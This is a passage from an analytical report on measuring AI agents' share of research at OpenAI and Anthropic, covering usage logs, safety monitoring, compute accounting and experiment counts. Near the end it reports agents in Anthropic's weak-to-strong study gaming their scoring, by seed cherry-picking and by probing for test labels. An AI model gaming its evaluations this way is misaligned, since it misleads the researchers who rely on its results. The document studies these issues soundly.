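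The 3.1 is also an average, and use is very uneven across the organisation. A tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $600, so mean use was at least $940 even if everyone else used nothing. The typical researcher may have had well under one agent running around the clock. OpenAI also counts as researchers people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the research. It says its figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly. These gaps make the August level too low, but they could make growth look too high if OpenAI fills them later.

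OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the October median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives September figures of $1,500 and $11,000. Running time grew more slowly. A Russian article on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that it had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

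| Measure | Mid-August | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | $600 | $2,400 | 4.0-fold |
| 90th percentile, per day | $7,000 | $23,000 | 3.3-fold |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8-fold |

Agents appeared to be doing four times as much as two months earlier if measured by the first row alone, but less than twice as much if measured by the last. Researchers may have switched to a model with a higher list price, or the agents may have written more text per hour. OpenAI may also have begun logging tools that were previously missing from its records, although this should have raised running time as well.

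Comparisons with the start of the year produce far larger multiples, mostly because the typical researcher used agents so little then. Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median of $14 a day in late March, which makes the August figure about 43 times higher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. This presumably refers to output tokens, as in OpenAI's comparison of departments, but readers could mistake it for 124 times as much research.

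OpenAI records the highest number of agents each researcher has running at the same time each day, including subagents, the helpers that an agent starts on its own. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers reached at least four agents and over a tenth reached 16, according to the Russian article. An agent that splits a job among three helpers for five minutes puts its user in the group with four or more for that day. An update that made agents start helpers more readily would therefore enlarge the group even if researchers didn't change how they work.

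A survey in the November update allows a rough estimate of how much human work an hour of agent running time is worth. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. At that rate, a team of ten would give up four people, which implies that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without. If the two teams do equal work, each person's agents add two thirds of a person's work. Spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, that makes an eight-hour agent-workday worth about 0.12 of a human workday, or slightly under an hour.

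This estimate has the weaknesses of self-reports, and it assumes that the amount of work done is proportional to headcount. The respondents may also have imagined working with weaker agents rather than with none, in which case the true value is higher. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of three, an agent-workday is worth less than half of a human workday.

### Anthropic's agents and decisions

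In September, Anthropic released counts of a different kind. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from that month, a figure connected to its safety monitoring. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that every action of these agents passes through an online monitor before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A record kept to stop dangerous actions is less likely to contain padding than one kept to show how busy a company's agents are.

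If both figures cover the same platform, dividing one by the other gives the rate at which the agents acted:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{decisions}}{30{,}000\ \text{agents} \times 24\ \text{hours} \times 31\ \text{days}} \approx 45\ \text{decisions per agent-hour}$$

An average of 45 decisions an hour is one every 80 seconds. An agent searching files and editing code can act several times a minute, so the average agent probably spends much of its running time reasoning at length or waiting for a program to finish. Individual agents could also be far from the average. If half of them watched training runs and made a decision every ten minutes, they would make six an hour, and the other half would have to make 84 to keep the average at 45. Both halves would still log the same number of agent-hours. OpenAI also sorts its agents' tokens by research activity and saw a notable increase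 this year in the monitoring of runs, so running time may be becoming a worse measure of work there.

The rate depends on the assumption that both figures cover the same agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes the billion decisions to "research and engineering agents", which fits the platform but doesn't prove the assumption. If some of the decisions came from elsewhere, the agents on this platform acted less often than the rate indicates.

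Two other published numbers allow a partial check. A second monitoring system, which examines agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two per 1,000, so the system must process between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. The 30,000 agents log about 5 million agent-hours a week. If all the transcripts were theirs, each would cover only three to six minutes and contain two to five decisions. Either most of these agents are very short-lived helpers, or the second system covers much more than this platform.

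The agent count is also hard to compare with OpenAI's figures. An average of 30,000 running agents is 90,000 agent-workdays a day. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1, Anthropic would need about 29,000 researchers at work daily, far more than it has. Its staff may use agents much more heavily than OpenAI's, or Anthropic may count an agent as running while it waits for an answer and OpenAI may not.

Anthropic later shared more data with METR for a November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, listed some of what METR had received. He mentioned benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing and interviews with researchers, but no usage logs. He also promised a report by Anthropic in the following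 weeks.

### What the list price leaves out

OpenAI calculates the dollar value of its researchers' use at the prices it charges customers. These figures don't show what the company pays internally, as Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI notes. Researchers don't have to cover a profit margin and presumably don't pay the bill themselves, so they have less reason to economise than customers do. The list price is still informative when chips are scarce, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

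Token prices also change. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. At those prices, the 300 million tokens a researcher's agents might use in a day would have cost about $600 in June and about $300 in September, for the same work. OpenAI's list prices may have moved differently, but a reader would still need to know which models the researchers used, and when, to convert the published dollar figures into tokens.

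OpenAI's internal costs can fall without changing the dollar value it reports for agent work. In The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI says one of its models helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Until OpenAI lowers its prices, it will report the same value for the same day of agent work.

Even an exact log of tokens and dollars would not show what the agents achieved, or which apparent gains were due to chance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to speed up a training program that volunteers had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also seemed to speed it up at first, but closer checks showed that these gains were due to chance.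 METR estimates that humans spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, although it considers this number very uncertain. Newer models may do better.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people read these figures, because it charges for tokens and benefits if customers regard heavy use as normal. It repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post for business customers, in a passage about the work that becomes worth doing as models improve.

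### Padding and leaderboards

In the first half of 2026, several technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and some employees inflated their totals, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, reportedly told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reported that by July Amazon and Meta had scrapped their internal tracking after employees used AI systems for useless tasks.

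The evidence about Meta is less clear than this suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an employee had built one leaderboard there, "Claudeonomics", and that it was closed, according to a notice on the page, because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said it had not asked the employee to take the page down. The company also had a separate official dashboard for software engineers. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company wanted high usage because records of real sessions could help train its next coding model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* printed this guess along with an account of a similar leaderboard at Microsoft. If the guess is right, even a pointless session could have some value to Meta, but it would not be research.

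Different kinds of padding affect different units. Tech.co's *What Is Tokenmaxxing and What Are the Dangers for Businesses?* lists long prompts, agents that run continuously and more expensive models. Long prompts raise token counts, agents left running raise running time and the number of agents at once, and a more expensive model may raise only the dollar figure. Giving the same task to four agents and keeping one answer quadruples the tokens and the running time, although this can be a sensible way to get a better answer. Agents can also add to the totals without any human intending it. For example, the 160 or so repeated "grind" runs in Anthropic's system card would have used tokens, tool calls and hours.

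None of these reports concerns researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. But if OpenAI's researchers did start padding their usage, it could affect the two kinds of average that OpenAI publishes very differently. Suppose 1,000 researchers each use three agent-workdays a day, or 3,000 in total. If 50 of them each leave 20 extra agents running around the clock, they add another 3,000. This doubles the total, and so the mean, but doesn't change the median researcher's usage. A few enthusiasts would find it much harder to distort the median, though a manager could still raise it by telling everyone to use agents more.

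A company that wanted to appear less automated could count a main agent and its helpers as one agent, leave out tools that are still changing, or report its internal costs instead of list prices. Each choice is defensible, and none would require a false entry in the logs. An outsider could detect these choices by comparing the company's totals with the model servers' raw records, which include every request regardless of which tool sent it.

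### Fewer questions for colleagues

Usage logs record what goes into agents, but OpenAI also offers some indirect evidence of what researchers get from them. The number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions have not moved to another channel with human support. Several teams with office hours for troubleshooting experiments have noticed falling attendance in 2026, and one has stopped holding them.

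The decline in requests for help would be harder to stage than high token use. An employee can leave an agent running overnight without losing anything, but she gains nothing by not asking for help when her experiment is stuck. The total would fall only if many people stopped asking, and they would probably have started again if the agents had given them bad answers. The decline also fits the colleagues' reports that agents are good at troubleshooting OpenAI's research infrastructure.

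Several other explanations are possible, however:

- The infrastructure may have become more reliable or its documentation better, so that fewer people needed help.
- Researchers may have moved their questions to private messages, which a search for other support channels would miss.
- OpenAI counts only top-level posts, so the total would fall if people asked more of their questions in replies.
- Experienced staff ask fewer basic questions, so a slowdown in hiring could have the same effect.
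- From 20 July OpenAI restricted its training systems after a security incident, and some training work fell sharply. Fewer runs might have meant fewer questions, although new restrictions could also have caused more.

The closed office hours are weaker evidence than the posts, because attendance is zero once a team stops holding sessions. OpenAI also chose which channel to show. A company with dozens of channels could probably find a declining one to support any claim it wanted to make, though this one is among the main places where researchers ask for help.

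OpenAI could rule out several of these explanations with records it already has. Its researchers started using agents at different times, so it could check whether each person began posting fewer questions when they started using agents heavily, much as He and colleagues did for merged code. More reliable infrastructure would reduce everyone's questions at about the same time, whereas help from agents would reduce early adopters' questions first. The comparison would miss questions that people had moved to private messages, and it would not show how much the questions that were no longer posted mattered. An agent that answers 20 routine questions a day saves experts some time, but the experiments it helps unblock may be good or bad ideas.

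## What does the compute spent on AI-run experiments show?

A researcher who lets an agent use 1,000 chips for a day can't use them for anything else that day. Compute records may therefore show how much a company will commit to an agent's work better than counts of lines or tokens do. Chan and colleagues expect companies to keep these records meticulously because they need them to control costs and plan infrastructure. But companies keep them mainly to divide up chips and budgets, which doesn't require knowing whether a person or an agent launched a job.

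### How a cluster accounts for chips

People who use a computing cluster normally submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue and assigns chips as they become free. A submission typically includes the script to run, the number of chips and a project tag, which determines whose budget is charged. The scheduler also records the account that submitted the job, the start and end times, and whether the job finished or crashed. Multiplying chips by hours gives chip-hours, so a job that holds 512 chips for six hours uses 3,072, even if the chips spend half that time waiting for data.

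Large companies own or rent several kinds of chips, so they have to convert chip hours to a common unit before adding them up. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of their compute in such a unit, for example hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion rate can change the agents' share of compute substantially. If agents ran experiments for 1,000 hours on new chips and people ran theirs for 2,000 hours on old ones, the agents' share is 33% when the two chips count equally and 60% when a new chip counts as three old ones. Partly for this reason, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates.

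An agent's own model runs on inference servers, which produce the usage logs, while the experiments it launches run on the training cluster and can use far more compute. An eight-hour job on 512 H100 chips uses 4,096 chip-hours. That costs about $8,200 at $2 per chip-hour, which the research organisation Epoch AI gave as the general industry price in its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending. By comparison, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used a little over $600 of inference a day in August 2026. A company that published only its spending on agents' inference could therefore leave out most of the compute that agents control.

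### Where the label "AI-run" comes from

If an agent submits a job from a researcher's terminal under her account, the scheduler logs it exactly as if she had typed the command herself, so the label "AI-run" has to come from another source.

The company could give agents their own accounts, which would identify the jobs they submit but not the ones they only prepare or watch. It could also link the scheduler's records to the agents' session logs. In Dean and Larsen's proposed database, each research job points to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, and the inference log points to the research jobs the agent launched. An auditor could then trace a job to its agent or an agent to its jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to sort jobs by activity, which is to have an AI classifier tag each job submitted to the cluster. A classifier could probably tell an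 evaluation from a training run by reading the script, but it would have trouble telling who decided to submit the job.

Even complete links leave open how much of the work must be the agent's. Take a team that uses 100,000 chip-hours in a week:

| Jobs | Chip-hours | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large training run | 70,000 | Watched it for crashes |
| 40 medium-sized experiments | 20,000 | Wrote the settings, which a researcher checked and submitted |
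| 150 small experiments | 10,000 | Set them up and launched them |

Agents launched 79% of the jobs, and those jobs used 10% of the compute. The jobs that agents set up or launched used 30%, and agents had some part in all of it. If the large run crashes halfway through and the agent restarts it, the scheduler records the second half as a new job of 35,000 chip-hours, submitted by the agent. The share of compute that agents launched then rises from 10% to 45%, so a restart that might have taken the agent a minute affects the figure more than all 150 of its own experiments.

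Agents' share of compute can also fall as they improve. If the agents in this example learned to test the same 150 ideas with experiments a tenth of the size, they would use 1,000 chip-hours instead of 10,000. Their share of the launched compute would drop from 10% to about 1%, even though the team would get the same answers and have 9,000 chip-hours left over.

### GovAI's two compute metrics

Chan and colleagues propose two metrics that don't require a company to decide which jobs were AI-run. One is the distribution of compute, or how many floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) the company uses for evaluation, experiments, internal inference, serving customers and each stage of training. A shift towards internal inference could mean that agents are doing more of the research, but it could also mean that the whole company is growing, so Chan and colleagues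 suggest comparing internal inference with the inference that customers use.

Comparing internal inference with customer inference also helps when models start to need less compute to run. A company might use 60 units of compute for training and experiments, 10 for internal inference and 30 for customers. Its engineers then halve the compute needed for each token. If agents and customers use as many tokens as before, internal inference falls from 10 units in 100 to 5 in 80, or from 10% to about 6% of the total, although the agents are doing the same work. The ratio of internal to customer inference stays at one to three. However, this ratio would fall if the company launched a popular product, and Chan and colleagues warn that markets and investors may heavily influence it.

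The distribution puts all experiments in one category, whether agents or people launch them. It therefore shows how much compute agents use to think, but not how much goes to the experiments they launch.

The other metric is the capital share of research spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research}}{\text{compute} + \text{labour} + \text{other research costs}} \times 100\%$$

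The idea is that as AI systems take over work from people, a company will spend relatively more on compute and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues consider this metric easy to produce because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. They also rate it as less sensitive than the distribution of compute.

The capital share is also easy to misread. A company that spends $300 million a year on research compute and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If compute prices double and the company runs the same experiments with the same staff, it will spend $600 million out of $700 million on compute, and its capital share will rise to 86%. If prices and the $400 million budget stay the same, the company can reach 86% through automation only by cutting its other costs from $100 million to $57 million and spending the savings on compute. Someone who saw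 only the rise from 75% to 86% could not tell whether compute prices had doubled or automation had cut other costs by more than two fifths. Valuing compute at a fixed price would remove this problem.

Larger compute budgets would still raise the capital share of research spending, whoever or whatever ran the additional experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's other research costs had stayed at $2 billion (an invented figure), its capital share would have risen from 71% to 82%. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the two metrics together to see whether the extra money went to inference or to training.

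Automation can also raise the capital share indirectly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because they need it to find out which of their ideas work. Automation would then have caused the extra spending even if people launched every experiment.

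### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic has published neither metric, but it has released two percentages that can be used to calculate a limit on AI-driven compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, names the allocation of compute as one of three measurements that the company wants the public to have. The figures cover a sample week from 13 to 20 July. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

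Let $R$ be all the research compute that Anthropic used that week and $D$ the part that went to AI-driven research. AI-driven safety work used $0.12D$. If AI-driven research is part of all research, this amount cannot be larger than the compute for all safety work, which was $0.06R$:

$$0.12D \le 0.06R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{R} \le 0.5$$

AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of the research compute. Both percentages are rounded. If the 6% is between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the 12% is between 11.5% and 12.5%, the limit is between 44% and 57%.

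The true share was probably well below the limit, because AI-driven research could have reached it only if all of Anthropic's safety compute had been AI-driven. For any lower share, the two percentages determine how much of the remaining research compute went to safety:

| AI-driven share of research compute | Safety share of the remaining compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
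| 50% | 0% |

For example, if at least 2% of the remaining compute went to safety, AI-driven research used at most 40% of the total. The figures don't set a useful minimum, and a share of 5% would also fit them.

The limit doesn't depend on how Anthropic defined safety work, as long as it used the same definition for both figures. According to a Reuters report, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A broader definition of safety work would have raised the safety percentages, but that would only have added a second limit, and this one would still hold.

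The definition of AI-driven research matters much more. If Anthropic counted the inference that agents use as AI-driven research but left it out of the research total, the AI-driven compute would not all be part of that total, and the limit would not hold. The news reports don't define the term. Anthropic's figures for August suggest two possible meanings. It could cover only the work that Claude led, which was 26% of the research work, or all the work that Claude led or collaborated on, which was more than 90%. If the wider meaning is right and July was similar, AI systems took part in nearly all the work, but the research they took part in used at most about half the compute. This could happen if people did the largest training runs without AI systems. Under the narrower meaning, 26% is well below the limit, though a share of work need not equal a share of compute.

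EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) treated the 12% as a direct measurement of automation, reporting that AI-driven research made up about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. Reuters, Mint, Infobae and the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, all describe the figure as the safety share of AI-driven compute, so EconoTimes is very likely wrong. Checking its figure against the limit would not reveal the mistake, because 12% is also below half. Bloomberg's report, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, said that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. It left out that the two percentages have different denominators, which readers would need to know to derive a limit.

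A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run can occupy much of a cluster for months and then end. Measuring research by compute gives little weight to work that needs few chips. Business Today reports that Anthropic makes this point about safety research, some of which relies more on human expertise. It applies equally to an agent that spends a day reading old results and planning one small experiment.

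Anthropic could replace the limit with an actual figure. To calculate the 12%, it must have measured or estimated the total compute used by AI-driven research. Dividing that total by all research compute would give the share.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 show how quickly compute can move from one category to another. When the company restricted its training systems on 20 July, after the security incident mentioned earlier, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores it receives for its attempts at tasks. On 7 August, OpenAI also restricted Astra, its newest class of models, to environments with higher security because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

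In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI did not state how large the two groups were, but these three numbers are enough to calculate their relative sizes. If Astra-class models had $A$ chips before the change and the others had $B$, then

$$0.172B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592A, \quad\text{so}\quad B \approx 2.9A.$$

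For every 100 chips allocated before the restrictions to the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models had about 25.5 before the restrictions and 10.4 afterwards. Other models went from 74.5 to 87.3, and the total fell by only about 2%. Within a week, roughly an eighth of the allocation had moved from the Astra-class label to other models.

OpenAI thinks researchers substituted other models for Astra, and says this agrees with anecdotal reports of people finding other uses for the chips. That is plausible, but teams were also still recovering from the restrictions of 20 July. Some may have finished adapting their work to the new environment that same week, which would have raised the allocation to other models anyway. The percentages also don't show whether researchers started new projects or ran the same experiments on different models.

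A job's label may also be misleading about its purpose. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute in Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments went to runs meant mainly to test safety and security improvements. An outsider who saw only the model and the type of training would have thought these runs were ordinary attempts to improve Astra.

Restrictions can also raise one kind of work's share of compute by cutting the rest. In August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. If safety jobs had used 10 of every 100 Astra chips and kept all 10 when the allocation fell by 59.2%, their share would have risen from 10% to about 25% without any additional safety research.

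OpenAI concluded that compute will shift to other uses under new controls. A limit on AI-run experiments would be even easier to get around than the limit on Astra. Researchers who lost access to Astra had to use a different model, but if they were barred from letting agents launch jobs, they could submit the same jobs themselves.

### An outside estimate of the division

Without a company's labels, outsiders can estimate compute spending only in very broad categories. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

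The estimate is rough. For one large training run, Epoch AI assumed that it lasted 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. These two ranges alone make the highest cost 3.7 times the lowest. But even if final training runs had cost twice the central estimate, 80% of OpenAI's research compute would have gone to something else.

The estimate is also old and covers only one company for one year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for customers, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The division of compute may have changed a good deal as spending grew. The estimate can't show how much of the research agents ran, but it indicates where AI-run experiments would appear in the accounts. If most research compute still goes to work other than final training runs, agents could come to direct most of it without ever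 launching a flagship model's training run.

### Changing the labels

Whether a run counts as training or as an experiment depends partly on what happens after it. Epoch AI counts a run as final training if it produced a released model. A company that used the same rule could not label a run until it had decided whether to release the model. If it shelved the model, months of chip-hours would count as experiments instead of training.

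This boundary affects the AI-run share when a company reports it as a share of experimental compute rather than of all research compute. If agents launch 30 of every 100 research chip-hours and people launch final training runs that take another 40, the agents' share is 30% of all research compute but 50% of experimental compute. If the company then reclassifies half of the final training as experiments, the 50% falls to 37.5%, even though the jobs are the same.

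A company can also easily change which jobs are labelled as AI-run while keeping its scheduler records accurate. To lower the figure, it can have agents prepare each job and leave a researcher to press Enter. To raise it, the company can take routine jobs that a timer used to launch, such as nightly tests of a model, and give them to an agent that only starts them.

Dean and Larsen consider misclassified compute one of the most worrying weaknesses in their own proposal. A company that has agreed to limit capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) might describe it as something else, and they note that this can happen without explicit deception. As one safeguard, each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The projects would be drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, so the largest projects,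 which matter most, would be the hardest to hide.

The definition can also make relabelling less attractive. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. That rule is sensible when it is clear in which direction a company would want to misreport. But a company might want to exaggerate or understate its AI-run experiments, and a rule that counts every doubtful job, or none, would help it do one or the other. Publishing the total with and without the doubtful jobs would show how much they affect the result.

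Compute is harder to pad than tokens, because wasteful runs on a full cluster take chips from other jobs. If a cluster's 100,000 chip-hours a week are all in use, raising the agents' share from 20% to 30% takes 10,000 chip-hours from other work. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours cost only $20,000, but researchers waiting in the queue would notice the delay. Very small runs hardly affect the agents' share. The 160 or so repeated runs in Anthropic's system card would have added a lot to a count of experiments but probably almost nothing to a total of chip-hours. An agent can still inflate the figure by reserving 64 chips for a job that needs eight, because the scheduler counts the chips a job holds. Records of how busy the chips were would reveal this.

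### Why the total is harder to falsify

All of these methods change how a company divides its chip-hours, but not the total. The total has a physical limit, since 100,000 chips can provide at most 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If the accounts include idle time, a company that overstates one category has to understate another. Outsiders can also compare the total with chip purchases and electricity use, and can sometimes estimate it without the company's help. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But electricity use doesn't show whether an agent or a person launched an experiment, because a chip draws much the same power in either case.

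The total can still be wrong. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use as idle compute, which makes up 7% of the total in their example. For a company with 100,000 chips, that would be nearly 1.2 million chip-hours a week, enough to hide many small experiments if nobody checked whether the machines were really idle.

A company may also use chips that belong to someone else. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a complete account of either company's compute has to include machines in another company's data centres. Dean and Larsen rank the use of external compute, along with misclassification, among the attacks that worry them most. If a contractor runs experiments on its own chips and sends back only the results, the AI company's scheduler has no record of the experiments.

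## What does the number of experiments show?

A company can count the jobs in its scheduler's records instead of adding up their chip-hours. Counting experiments seems to measure research more directly than counting lines of code, tokens or chips, because AI researchers find out what works mainly by trying it. But a count gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a month-long training run, and "experiment" can mean anything from one job to a whole study.

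### One study or 200 experiments

Suppose the researcher who wanted to reorder her training data compares two orders at four model sizes. She tries five learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each training step, because the best one may differ from case to case. Results also depend on the random numbers a run starts from, so she runs each combination with five random seeds. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 200 runs.

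| Unit | What it is | Count for this study |
|---|---|---|
| Job | One entry in the scheduler's log | 230, if 30 runs crash once and restart as new jobs |
| Run | One model trained with one group of settings | 200 |
| Sweep | A set of runs that tries many settings | 8, one for each order and model size |
| Question | Something the researcher wanted to know | 1 |

If the researcher had trained all the models one after another in a single job, the number of jobs would have dropped from 230 to 1. She might say that she had asked two questions: whether the order matters, and whether it matters more for larger models. A company can count jobs and runs from its logs, but someone has to decide which runs belong to the same question.

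A count of jobs also includes failed attempts. In OpenAI's November update, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them. An agent that needs three attempts to start a run may log three jobs and so look busier than one that starts it on the first attempt.

### OpenAI's record month

OpenAI reported in September that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026. In August it reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the rise correlates with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. The company says such figures are relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret.

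OpenAI's notes on its methods define "researcher", but not "experiment" or "active experimenter". Fortune (2026) reported the figure as experiments per researcher, which could change quite differently. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 researchers run 500 experiments in a month, which is 10 per active experimenter and 5 per researcher. Agents then make experiments so easy that another 25 people run two each. The average per researcher rises to 5.5, but the average per active experimenter falls to 7.3, although nobody is running fewer experiments than before. If those 25 people later stopped, OpenAI's average, which is per active experimenter, would go back up.

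The correlation with Codex use is weak evidence that agents caused the rise, because compute was growing over the same period. August was also unusual because OpenAI had just restricted its training systems, and researchers moved work from Astra to other models. If those models were smaller, the same chips could have run more experiments. Teams also had to adapt their workflows to the new environment, which probably took some test runs. OpenAI doesn't connect these events with the record. The count had been rising all year, so these events could explain only part of the increase.

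### Separating agents from compute

Suppose experiments per experimenter triple while compute per experimenter doubles. The average experiment then uses

$$\frac{2}{3} \approx 67\%$$

as much compute as before, or a third less. If experiments had stayed the same size, twice the compute would have paid for twice as many. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from making them smaller.

The compute figure has to be per experimenter too. If a company's total compute doubles but it also has a quarter more experimenters, each has only 1.6 times as much compute. If each experimenter also runs three times as many experiments, the average compute per experiment has fallen by almost half.

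This correction still doesn't isolate the effect of agents, which may have contributed to both factors. For example, the company might buy 50% more chips while agents working overnight raise the share of chips in use from 60% to 80%. The compute in use doubles, but without the agents it would have risen by only 50%. Experiments may also have become smaller because agents designed them better or because people switched to smaller models.

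Other records could help to tell the explanations apart:

- If agents explain the rise, each researcher should run more experiments after starting to use agents heavily, even with the same allocation of chips.
- If compute explains it, the count should rise when new chips arrive, including among people who rarely use agents, and experiments should stay about the same size.
- If smaller runs explain it, the median run should use fewer chip-hours, and the number of questions should grow more slowly than the number of runs.

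All three could be true at once. The first check is stronger if the company also knows which jobs agents launched. Chan and colleagues note that systems for classifying compute use still need to be developed.

### Experiments with a score to beat

Even if agents explain the rise, their experiments might not lead to findings. The best evidence that they can comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents worked on the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training data. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

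The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%.

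Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, according to Anthropic, and reached 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran their own experiments, and shared results with each other. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

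The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new methods and start from the researchers' versions of the old ones. People also chose the problem, wrote the scoring rule and gave each agent a different direction to explore. When the agents had to find their own directions, they made slower progress and converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The number of runs doesn't measure this loss of variety, because nine agents can log as many runs testing variants of one idea as they can testing nine different ideas.

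The findings held up unevenly outside the original test. Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures showing that, on two new kinds of data, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding figure was still double the human baseline. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. The researchers tried a third method, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's judgements, and that the method may still be sound.

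The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. If scores vary normally between seeds, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on average, even though the method hasn't changed. Agents also worked out the correct labels for some test examples by submitting both possible answers and seeing which raised the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks and recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets. The best method also succeeded on two other kinds of data, which suggests that its results didn't come only from such tricks. However, a log of the agents' runs would include the tricks along with the discoveries.

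### Experiments without a score

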